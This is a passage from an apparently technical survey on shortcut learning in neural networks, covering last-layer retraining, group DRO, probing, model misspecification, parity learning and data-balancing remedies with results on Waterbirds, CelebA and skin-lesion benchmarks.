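Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO learns better features or weights existing features better by retraining the last layer after both ordinary training and group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy before retraining was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After retraining, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across their six image and text datasets, no robust method beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 percentage points after this step. Retraining did not improve the best group DRO networks except on satellite images,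 where the researchers attribute the gain to a change in the years the pictures came from. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by weighting existing features better.

On CelebA, stronger weight decay also reduced networks' reliance on gender without improving their features for hair colour. Networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings compared, but the highest once the last layer was refitted.

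The spurious feature can also become less decodable even as a network relies on it. For many of the CelebA networks, a probe identified gender less accurately after the network was trained on the benchmark than before. The amount of information about a feature in the activations is evidently a poor measure of how much that feature influences the network's answer.

Izmailov and colleagues found that architecture and pretraining affected how well networks learned the intended feature much more than robust training methods did. If pretraining supplies most of the intended feature, later training methods will differ little when compared.

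### When training weakens or loses the feature

How much of the intended feature a network still learns depends on how often the shortcut fails in training, how much harder the intended feature is to compute, and which of the two predicts the label better.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the first of these using coloured digits. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch to sort the digits into five classes, each with its own usual colour, and measured worst-group accuracy.

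| Colour matches the class | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.5 | – |
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

The network's own accuracy collapses long before the digit becomes hard to decode. With a 95% correlation, retraining recovers nearly all of the loss, but with almost no exceptions the features are clearly worse. (The 77.3% in the last row is hard to interpret without an untrained network for comparison, because digits are simple images.)

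The effect of complexity is clearest in images of a digit above a car or truck. When the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle, the vehicle could barely be decoded, with accuracy at about the 61.4% baseline (guessing would give 50%). It could be decoded with high accuracy once 1% of the images were exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues note that this is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks use only the digit, because Shah's experiments had no exceptions.

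Training can even make a predictive feature less decodable than it was in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which two properties each always predicted the label. When the properties were colour and shape, colour was nearly perfectly decodable from AlexNet after training, but shape was less decodable from some layers than it had been before. When they were shape and texture, texture likewise became less decodable. The networks preferred the properties that a probe could decode more easily before training.

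In another experiment, a fully connected network learned to classify lists of 32 binary numbers. A hard feature based on XOR matched the label in 90% of examples, while the proportion matched by an easy linear feature was varied. The network preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network was using it, and non-linear probes did little better than linear ones. Probes could still decode individual inputs with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept some information about the inputs that make up the hard feature without combining them.

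The small training set may have contributed to this result, since 256 examples gave the network little opportunity to learn XOR once the easy feature had reduced the loss. But LaBonte and Muthukumar proved a similar suppression of XOR for much larger samples, so a lack of data is probably not the whole explanation.

### A less reliable intended feature

In Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label better than the background does, which may be why the network still learns the bird feature. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) studied what happens when the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut, as in case (b), in *Freeze then Train*.

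They analyse a linear network with two layers that predicts a number y. The intended feature gives y with an error of variance η_c², and the spurious feature equals y plus an error of variance η_s². The predictor with the lowest training loss uses both, and gives the intended feature a share of

α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²).

The intended feature's share is 0.8 if the spurious feature has four times its error variance, and 0.2 if the variances are reversed. The first layer learns mixtures of the two features in roughly these proportions. At test time the spurious feature no longer carries information about y, but refitting the last layer can only rescale and recombine the mixtures. When the intended feature's share is small, amplifying it also amplifies noise from the spurious feature.

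Ye and colleagues prove that when the intended feature is less noisy, the test error after retraining approaches a value no higher than

(1 + η_c²/η_s²) × (lowest possible error).

If the ratio is one quarter, the error is at most 25% above the lowest possible error. When the intended feature is noisier, the proven bound is a lower bound instead, and it can reach three times the lowest possible error if the ratio is 4.

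To test this on Waterbirds, they flipped labels so that the label didn't match the bird in up to 10% of training examples, while it still didn't match the background in 5%. They then compared the features of networks trained on these data with the original ImageNet features, refitting the last layer on each. Some labels used for refitting were wrong, but the test labels were correct. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

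| Labels that contradict the bird | Trained on Waterbirds | ImageNet features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 |

Training on the bird benchmark stopped helping at about the point where the bird became a less reliable predictor of the label than the background. With 10% of the labels flipped, training had removed useful information that was in the pretrained network. On images that stacked digits and photographs, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12 points. On CelebA, training still helped slightly with 10% of the labels flipped, so the change from helping to hurting does not occur everywhere.

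Last-layer retraining may therefore help less in a structural conflict. If a network for reading X-rays learned to use the hospital because the lungs were a less reliable cue, it may also have learned worse features for the lungs. To address this, Ye and colleagues propose freezing part of the pretrained features before training the rest.

### Shape features in an ImageNet network

Last-layer retraining also shows that only part of the preference for texture lies in the final layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, far short of the 81% that comes from training all the layers on those images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

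The frozen features therefore still contain some information about shape that the original last layer underused, but much less than training on stylized images can produce. This comparison relies on the shape bias score, so it has the same problems as the score.

Another result suggests that the last layer strongly influences the score. A ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary photographs had a shape bias of 20.5%, about the same as the standard network. But it did better than the standard network at segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture), which suggests that it had learned better shape features.

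### Which layers lose it?

A feature may be missing from the last layer's input but present earlier in the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to the loss.

Researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers and used two versions of the same data, one clean and one with a shortcut, such as a small digit in the corner that usually indicated the class. To measure what the early blocks lost, they trained those blocks on the shortcut data and the later blocks on clean data. They trained both parts at the same time so that the later blocks could adapt as the early ones changed. If the combined network made more errors than one trained entirely on clean data, the early blocks had discarded useful information.

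No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the four architectures tested. Shallow blocks contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature and deep blocks by losing the intended one, though this varied with the dataset and architecture. Hermann and Lampinen's AlexNet results are consistent with the loss in deep blocks, since features that the task did not require became less decodable from layer to layer.

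On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last block along with the last layer gave worst-group accuracies of 90.7% and 83.0%, lower than the 93.1% and 88.3% from retraining the last layer alone. Retraining more layers might be expected to help if deep layers lose most of the intended feature, but the small balanced set used for retraining may not have been enough to fit so many weights.

*SpurAudio* (2026) reports on networks that classify sounds from one or five labelled examples. In a small convolutional network, accuracy was 5% to 10% lower when the background sounds changed, whichever layer's activations the classifier used, including the first. This shows that information about the background is available early, though not necessarily because of training, since the background is already in the recording.

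### What a probe can miss

A network can make full use of a feature that is hard to see in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a fully connected network to output two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in its last hidden layer.

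In a plot of the two directions with the most variance, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy property. From that plot alone, one could conclude that the network ignored the hard property, although it output that property correctly every time. Training on the hard property before the easy one narrowed the gap between the two, so the strength of a feature in the activations depends partly on when the network learned it.

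This can also mislead a linear probe. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that probes have a simplicity bias of their own. Written in terms of its effect v_k on the score along each direction, after scaling all directions to equal variance, a max-margin probe minimises

Σ_k v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the original variance along direction k. If the shortcut's direction has 25 times the variance of the intended feature's, the same effect on the score costs 25 times less along the shortcut. When the data used to fit the probe still contain the shortcut, the probe may therefore rely on it and miss an intended feature that is present.

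Their remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between directions and gives them all the same variance. In a simulation similar to that of Puli and colleagues, ordinary logistic regression again relied on the shortcut, but after whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples. Whitening can also magnify directions that contain only noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances first. Kirichenko and colleagues rescale each number separately, which doesn't remove the correlations between them.

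### Retraining can leave the shortcut in place

A retrained classifier may still rely on the shortcut even if its worst-group accuracy is high. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in the training set show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches into some of the photographs to create malignant examples with patches for retraining and testing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

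| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Malignant, with pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |

Accuracy on the original worst group rose by 21 points, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17. Before retraining, pasting a patch onto malignant lesions made almost no difference to accuracy, so the network's errors on them may have come more from their rarity (12% of the training set) than from the patch. If so, balancing the classes would explain the extra false alarms and much of the improvement.

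After retraining, accuracy was higher with a patch than without one for both classes. A classifier that used only the lesion should show no such difference, unless the lesions differed between the groups. The patches on benign cases were real and those on malignant cases were pasted, so the new last layer may have learned to tell real patches from pasted ones. It had at most 60 pictures from each group to learn from.

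Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the second-to-last layer. Some responded to the lesion and others to the patch, and retraining the final layer could keep the lesion neurons and drop the patch neurons. But some neurons responded to the patch when the picture had one and to the lesion when it didn't. A new final layer can change the weight of such a neuron but can't separate its two responses. The evidence comes from activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that a neuron responds to, and Le and colleagues caution that these maps may be inaccurate.

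## Could the intended feature have been beyond the model's reach?

A new final layer can use only what the earlier layers compute. A shortcut can slow the learning of the intended feature, but some networks may lack that feature because no setting of their weights computes it. This is misspecification, case (d) of the opening section. If it were common, simplicity bias would explain less than it seems to, because it cannot be the reason a network failed to learn a rule that the network could not represent.

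### The closest rule available

Training a classifier with cross-entropy is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the observed labels, and lowering the loss raises it. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of label y for input x, and q(y|x) the model's. As the number of examples grows, the average log-likelihood approaches

E[log q(Y|X)] = E[log p(Y|X)] − D(p‖q),

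where D(p‖q) = E[log(p(Y|X)/q(Y|X))] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The first term on the right does not depend on the model, so the model with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest divergence from the truth.

This argument does not require the model class to contain the true probabilities. Stanford University's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) make the argument for probability densities and conclude that, if one member of the class is closest to the truth, the maximum likelihood estimate converges to that member under suitable regularity conditions. The notes cite Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models", in Econometrica's *Volume 50, Issue 1* (1982), for a rigorous statement of those conditions.

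Suppose the class contains no rule based on the bird, and the closest rule it does contain uses the background. More data from the same source will then only bring the learner nearer to the background rule. The theorem also assumes that the learner maximizes the likelihood, which gradient descent may fail to do, so the learner will reach the closest rule at best.

Bayesian learning has the same limit. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every member of the class and updates them as data arrive. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the probability ends up on a set of one or more members and may keep shifting among them. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that even in infinite-dimensional models the probability gathers near the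 members with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution.

A misspecified problem can also be underspecified, so that the learner fails to settle on one answer. Suppose that a coin is fair, but the model allows only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. If the learner starts with no preference, its odds in favour of 75% after any number of tosses are 3 to the power of (heads − tails). After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by around 100, so the learner is almost certain of one wrong value, and later tosses can make it almost certain of the other.

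Training data in which the shortcut fails can change which available rule fits best, but it cannot make the model able to represent the intended rule. If the model can represent the true label probabilities, they remain the best solution for any mix of inputs, as long as each input keeps the same label probabilities. If the model cannot represent them, the best solution depends on the mix.

### XOR with and without hidden units

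The XOR data of LaBonte and Muthukumar show both situations. The label is −x₁x₂, and the shortcut x₃ differs from it in a minority of the examples, a share λ. Every input is +1 or −1, so the three relevant inputs have eight combinations. The shortcut matches the label in four of them, which each make up (1 − λ)/4 of the data, and differs from it in the other four, which each make up λ/4.

A linear classifier cannot compute XOR. For a fixed value of x₃, the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are the corners of a square whose opposite corners share a label, and a straight line can put at most three of them on the correct side. The classifier can still do slightly better than the shortcut. For example, the sign of

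2x₃ − x₁ − x₂ − 1

is right for all four majority combinations and for the minority combination in which all three inputs are +1. Its accuracy is (1 − λ) + λ/4 = 1 − 3λ/4, or 92.5% when λ is 0.1. To get any more minority combinations right, a linear classifier must get a majority one wrong, which raises accuracy only if λ is greater than one third.

Logistic regression does not find this classifier. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the data unchanged, so the weights on those two inputs must be zero at the minimum expected loss. The weight on x₃ is the shortcut's log-odds, ln((1 − λ)/λ). The closest linear rule by KL divergence is thus the pure shortcut, although a more accurate linear rule exists.

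| Minority share λ | Most accurate linear rule | Weight on x₃ with lowest logistic loss | Accuracy with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.25% | 4.60 | 99% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 50% | 75% | 0 | 50% (a guess) |

The added exceptions weaken the shortcut without putting anything in its place. When the shortcut is useless, logistic regression learns nothing at all.

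Four hidden ReLU units remove the limitation. The function

½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

is +1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). This network gives the correct label for every input at every value of λ.

Gradient descent can still produce a network that relies on the shortcut. In one of LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, with λ = 0.1 and ten hidden units, the shortcut weights grew throughout the run while the XOR feature stayed suppressed, as in the training phases described earlier. A network that follows x₃ makes the same predictions as the logistic regression, which are right for 90% of the examples and wrong for the whole minority. The regression cannot do much better, but the network could classify every example correctly.

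Two changes to the data distinguish these causes. Adding minority examples leads the simulated networks to learn XOR, while the logistic regression falls to chance accuracy. Deleting x₃, the shortcut, leaves the regression at 50% accuracy, but a network of this kind can then learn XOR. Perfect training accuracy doesn't distinguish the causes, because a linear classifier with more random inputs than examples can usually memorise every training label even though it can't express XOR.

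### Removing the shortcut

When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, networks learned the slab coordinates perfectly from the same number of examples. The networks can therefore learn the slab rule, which means they can represent it. At least a fully connected network can also represent it on the original inputs, because restoring the linear coordinate with a weight of zero doesn't change the network's answers.

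The comparison with a noisy linear coordinate is especially well controlled. The training set had 40,000 examples in both conditions. Shah and colleagues trained networks to learn the slabs alone with a learning rate of 0.3, batches of 256, a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0005. They also tried these settings with the noisy coordinate present, as one of 180 combinations, and training there could run for up to 10 million updates. If these settings had led a network to learn the slabs there too, it would have had nearly perfect validation accuracy and been selected in the search. The selected networks all relied on the noisy coordinate. The presence of the simple feature therefore caused the failure, not the model class, the amount of data or an unlucky choice of settings.

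The evidence is a little weaker for the stacked pictures of digits and vehicles. GoogLeNet's 95.4% accuracy without the digits shows that it could learn most of that task, but Shah and colleagues give no such figure for the other three architectures. A convolutional network also applies the same filters to both halves of a stacked picture, so it cannot ignore the digit just by setting some input weights to zero. A closer control would pair the digits with the vehicles at random, so that the network had to learn to ignore the digit, as it would need to do in use.

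If a network passes the removal test, it can learn the remaining feature with that architecture, amount of data and training method. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model class might not contain the rule, gradient descent might be unable to find it, the sample might be too small, or the remaining input might not determine the label.

### Networks that see only patches

Some image classifiers cannot use the overall arrangement of a picture because of how they combine information. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019), Brendel and Bethge built networks that examine small patches separately and average the results. The score for class c is

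s_c = (1/P) Σ_p g_c(x_p),

where x_p is the p-th of P patches and g_c is a learned function that gives the evidence for class c in one patch. The average does not depend on where the patches are. If they don't overlap, shuffling them leaves every score unchanged.

The picture pairs of Doshi and colleagues rearrange the same pieces into two different animals. If no patch crosses the edge of a piece, a patch-limited network gives both pictures the same scores, so it can get at most one of them right, however much it trains on such pairs. Real patch-limited networks use overlapping patches, which contain some information about how neighbouring pieces join, so the limit is less strict in practice.

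Patch-limited networks still do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so local evidence is a good proxy for the category there. Stylized ImageNet removes much of this proxy by making texture uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues found that patch-limited networks did much worse than a ResNet-50 when both were trained and tested on the stylized images, as one would expect if the former could not use the remaining cue.

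The same explanation doesn't apply to the texture preference of a standard ResNet-50, whose later layers can combine information from the whole picture. Training on stylized images showed that a ResNet-50 can classify by shape, as measured by the conflict images, but not that it could learn to recognise whole arrangements. The success of patch-limited networks suggests that a ResNet-50 might not learn arrangements from ImageNet because it can label most of the photographs without them.

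### Rules that gradient descent cannot find

Parity functions are the standard example of rules that a network can express but gradient descent cannot find in a reasonable time. The proof in the opening section covered one fixed parity and a simple kind of network. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, makes the broader argument that when a parity is over an unknown subset of the inputs, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset it is.

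To see why, take d random inputs, each +1 or −1, and let y be the product of those in the unknown subset. With the squared loss ½(f − y)², the expected gradient for a weight w is

E[f · g] − E[y · g],

where f is the network's output and g = ∂f/∂w. Only the second term depends on the subset. There are 2^d possible subsets, and their parity functions are uncorrelated with each other. It follows that the squares of E[y · g], added up over all the subsets, equal E[g²]. Their average is therefore E[g²]/2^d.

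With 30 inputs, the informative part of the gradient is typically about 1/33,000 the size of g. Random variation in a gradient estimated from n examples is of order 1/√n, so it takes around a billion examples for the informative part to stand out from this variation. Changing the network's architecture changes f and g but doesn't affect this calculation, unless the architecture was built around the right subset.

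XOR doesn't have this problem because it involves only two inputs. A hundred inputs form 4,950 pairs, so by the same reasoning the informative part can be as large as about 1/70 of g for a typical pair, and a few thousand examples are enough to detect it. How hard a rule is for gradient descent to learn therefore depends on how many similar rules it must be distinguished from, as well as on whether the network can express it.

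Shah and colleagues mention that slab features belong to a family of periodic functions that gradient methods fail to learn when there are many bands. Their networks quickly learned slabs with five or seven bands. With enough bands, a network would presumably fail the same removal test, even if it were wide enough to express the rule.

Shah and colleagues also report a failure of this kind on data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab coordinates. They used adversarial training and varied the size of the changes that the network had to withstand. For small changes, networks with 1,000 units per layer succeeded by using the 5-slabs alone. To withstand changes larger than 0.30 in length, a classifier has to use both kinds of slab. By their account, the networks were expressive enough to do this for changes of up to about 0.62, but above 0.30 training returned classifiers with 50% accuracy. Doubling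 the width didn't help, and they attribute the failure to optimisation.

When a network fails to learn a rule, the failure looks the same whether the network cannot express the rule or gradient descent cannot find it. One way to tell these cases apart is to construct weights by hand that implement the rule, as one can for parity. This is rarely possible for a network that classifies photographs.

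### Labels that depend on missing information

In other cases the network can compute a sensible rule from the input, but the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. An example is the ink markings around skin lesions, a case that D'Amour and colleagues take from a 2019 report by Winkler and colleagues.

The doctors may have known how quickly a lesion had grown, what it felt like or whether the patient had had skin cancer before, and no model can recover those facts from the lesion's appearance. The ink would not be there in the intended use, because the network would make its prediction before a doctor had judged the lesion.

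The linear model of Ye and colleagues shows how strongly this can favour the ink. With their error variances, η_c² for the intended feature and η_s² for the spurious one, the lowest possible training loss is

η_c² η_s² / (2(η_c² + η_s²)),

while a predictor that uses only the intended feature has a loss of at least η_c²/2. The second is larger by a factor of 1 + η_c²/η_s². If the lesion's appearance leaves four times as much variance unexplained as the ink does, ignoring the ink multiplies the loss by five.

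This is only partly a problem of reach. The model class may well contain the best estimate of cancer risk from the lesion alone, but the photograph does not contain enough information for a perfectly accurate answer. The case is therefore one of structural conflict. A larger network would not help, and more marked photographs from the same clinics would leave the ink just as useful. Giving the network the patient's history might reduce its need for the ink.

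A network trained on photographs without ink would probably score lower than one trained on photographs with it, even if it used the lesions' appearance equally well. A removal test is therefore misleading if one expects the original accuracy. Dermatologists' accuracy on the same unmarked photographs would roughly indicate how much diagnostic information the images contain, although a network may detect features that dermatologists miss.

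Missing information is a less likely explanation when the inputs are ordinary photographs of objects. D'Amour and colleagues point out that in many perception problems the relevant features are enough to predict the label with high certainty. In their view, the training data often lack examples that separate those features from the spurious ones.

### What removal cannot settle in photographs

In the coordinate data, researchers know exactly what remains after they delete the simple feature, but nobody can list every feature in a photograph. Shah and colleagues introduce simplicity bias with the task of telling white swans from bears, in which colour works except for polar bears and shape would work almost always. Researchers could try to remove the simple feature by converting the pictures to greyscale, but a white swan would still be brighter than a brown bear. If they also equalised brightness,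 the network might use feathers and fur, or water and forest. High accuracy after each removal would show that the network can learn some other rule, but not that it can learn the shape of a bear.

The same doubt applies to birds on plain grey backgrounds. The ResNet-50 that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on these images learned a rule that doesn't need the background. That rule might use the bill, the plumage or the way seabirds hold their wings. Whether any of these is the intended feature depends on what the designers want the classifier to handle.

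Failure is just as hard to interpret. The standard ResNet-50 did badly on the picture pairs, perhaps because its architecture limits it or because training on ImageNet does little to reward learning arrangements. One could test this by training it on many such pairs, with pieces and animals that vary enough to prevent memorisation. Success would show that it can learn to use arrangement, but failure could still be due to limited expressibility, poor optimisation or too few samples.

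People can recognise the objects in these pictures, so the pictures contain enough information for the task. But a given network may be unable to use that information, or to learn to use it from a million photographs.

Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by defining the intended behaviour through tests. D'Amour and colleagues adopt the idea of a contract, an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave that a stress test can falsify. A contract for the swan and bear classifier might cover polar bears, black swans and both animals in zoos. If one network meets that contract after training on suitable pictures, misspecification cannot explain why another network with the same architecture and starting weights fails it. This conclusion holds only for the tests in the contract, so a network that passes them could still depend on a cue that none of them varies.

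## Which changes to data or training make a network use the intended feature?

Trying a remedy for a shortcut also tests explanations of what caused it. As in the removal test, if a remedy works without changing the architecture, that rules out misspecification. The other explanations are harder to separate, because some remedies change which rule scores best, while others change only which rule training tends to reach.

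### Training on the worst group

Group DRO, which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss, is a remedy of the first kind. In case (b), where the bird predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and the background 95%, the background rule has the higher average accuracy. But it gets every photograph with a misleading background wrong, while the bird rule is right 90% of the time in every group. Group DRO therefore favours the bird rule in both a structural conflict and an underspecified problem, so its success doesn't show which of the two was present.

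Sagawa and colleagues train the network and a set of group weights q_g together. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × the example's loss), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on that example, multiplied by q_g.

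Groups with high losses gain weight quickly. Suppose η_q is 0.1 and one of four groups has a loss of 2 while the others each have a loss of 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the high-loss group's weight would rise from 25% to 69% if the losses stayed the same.

Like reweighting, group DRO does little for a network that can fit every training example. With standard settings, it had a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and did no better than ordinary training on CelebA (41.1% for both). A strong penalty on large weights raised the Waterbirds figure to 84.6%, and stopping training early instead raised it to 86.0%.

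Even with the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test pictures than on training pictures for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training after a similar search. Mean accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%.

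Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which on Waterbirds means knowing the background of all 4,795 pictures. It also needs group labels on the validation set to choose the settings.

### Discarding most of the data

A much simpler method nearly matches it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group to the size of the smallest before training. On Waterbirds this leaves 56 pictures in each of four groups, or 224 in total, and discards 95% of the training set. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1%.

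A linear model illustrates why removing surplus majority examples works. The core feature predicted the label almost perfectly, the spurious feature was four times as large but less reliable, and there were 1,200 noise inputs. When trained on all the data, the model used the spurious feature for most examples and the noise to memorise the rest. Removing the surplus majority examples made the same model rely on the core feature. Reweighting the groups also worked, but only if training stopped at the right time.

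The model had the same inputs in all three runs, so it could have expressed the intended rule in any of them. More ordinary examples would not have helped. Idrissi and colleagues use results like this to question the advice to "just collect more data", but that advice fails only if the new data repeat the old correlation. Adding photographs of ducks on lawns raises the proportion of ducks shown on land, and subsampling raises it by removing photographs of ducks on water.

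As with last-layer retraining, the network's bird features came mostly from ImageNet, not from the 224 pictures. The result therefore shows that a pretrained ResNet-50 can learn the bird rule from a few hundred balanced pictures.

The method used to balance the groups can matter too. *Last Layer Re-Training* used subsampling, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that for Swin-Tiny, a small transformer, whether retraining succeeds depends on whether the groups are balanced by subsampling, repeating examples or reweighting the loss.

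### Finding the exceptions from the network's mistakes

Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this by using a network's errors to find the exceptions. They train a first network for a limited time and list the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second network on the same data, with each listed example repeated λ times.

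In Waterbirds, a first network that followed the background exactly would misclassify only the 240 exceptions, the pictures whose background doesn't match the label. If the second network saw each of these λ = 19 times, they would count as 4,560 pictures, against 4,555 with a matching background, and the background would no longer predict the label. The first network's training must stop early, because after long training it fits the exceptions too and the list of misclassified pictures is empty. The list will also contain mislabelled pictures, which the second network then sees λ times.

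Liu and colleagues' method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. They trained without group labels but used them on a validation set to choose settings such as λ and the length of the first stage. They report that the method closes 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over the four standard benchmarks.

Much of that gain seems to come from the choice of settings. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. The table shows test worst-group accuracy in percent. For the last column, they chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

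| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | Mean of four benchmarks | Same mean, no group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Sampling classes equally | no | 86.1 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Balanced subsampling | yes | 89.1 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

With this tuning, ordinary training does as well as Just Train Twice on Waterbirds. Without group labels for validation, Just Train Twice does slightly worse than ordinary training on average. Group DRO keeps a clear advantage only on MultiNLI, where it scores 78.0% and no other method exceeds 70%.

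The 85.5% for ordinary training is also evidence about the cause, because the same architecture, loss and training pictures gave much lower scores in other studies. Using group labels only to choose a learning rate and a stopping point was enough to produce a network that relies mostly on the bird.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

Ensembles and adversarial training are two common ways of making networks more reliable that do not need group labels. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and adversarial training trains a network on examples altered to fool it. Shah and colleagues tried both on their synthetic data, and neither made networks use the complex features.

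The ensemble experiment used data with a simple linear coordinate that carried no information for half the examples, so predictions based on it alone were right 75% of the time. Every other coordinate was a 7-slab that determined the label. Single networks and ensembles of three, five and ten networks all reached 75% accuracy. All the networks relied on the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions did not correct them.

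Ensembles did help when every coordinate was a 5-slab, which led the networks to use different coordinates. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 points. An ensemble can combine features that its members already use, but when one feature is much easier than the rest, every member uses that one.

Adversarial training made networks more robust on images that stack a digit on a vehicle. Under attacks that could slightly change every pixel, the accuracy of three standard architectures rose from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that these networks still did not use the vehicle. The networks had learned a more robust way to recognize the digit, which was enough to satisfy the new training objective.

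### Limiting the size of the output

Gradient starvation occurs because a network that classifies an example confidently learns almost nothing more from it. Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared output of the network to the cross-entropy loss. For a single example with margin m, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)m²,

where λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest at a finite margin, about 1.6 when λ = 0.1, and increasing the margin any further makes it worse.

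In the two-weight model from the section on gradient descent, the margin is w₂ + 3w₁ on an ordinary example (3y, y) and w₂ − 3w₁ on an exception (−3y, y). The penalised loss is lowest when both margins are 1.6, which requires w₁ = 0. The model then uses only the second feature, however rare the exceptions are.

Without exceptions, the penalty does not change the preference, because every gradient still points along (3, 1).

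The margin-control losses of Puli and colleagues are based on the same idea, but their guarantee for linear models fails when there are more random inputs than examples. A model can then give every example the same margin by following the shortcut and memorising the exceptions.

When these penalties work, they test the cause of a shortcut more specifically than group DRO does. They use no group labels in training and give no group extra weight, so if the shortcut disappears, ordinary cross-entropy's preference for large outputs was at least part of the cause. Group labels can still affect the result if they are used in the validation set to choose λ.

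### Why the data cannot break a tie

When the data contain no exceptions, the penalty fails for a reason that applies to every training method. Suppose two teams have identical photographs with identical labels, and the bird and the background always agree, as in case (a). One team wants a bird classifier and the other wants a background classifier. Any training method, including one that makes random choices, has the same chance of returning a given classifier to either team.

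Both teams then show the trained classifier a duck on a lawn. The first team wants "water bird" and the second wants "land bird". If the method produces a classifier that answers "water bird" with probability p, it succeeds with probability p for the first team and 1 − p for the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so no method can do better than chance for both teams. A method that always prefers the complex feature would work for the first team but always fail for the second.

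A method that succeeds in case (a) must therefore use information beyond the labelled training photographs. This can be a prior belief about which kind of feature is intended, perhaps built into the architecture or the pretraining. A few labelled photographs in which the cues disagree are also enough in principle. Even if one label in ten were wrong, three such photographs whose labels all matched the bird would favour the bird as the intended feature by 9³, or 729 to 1.

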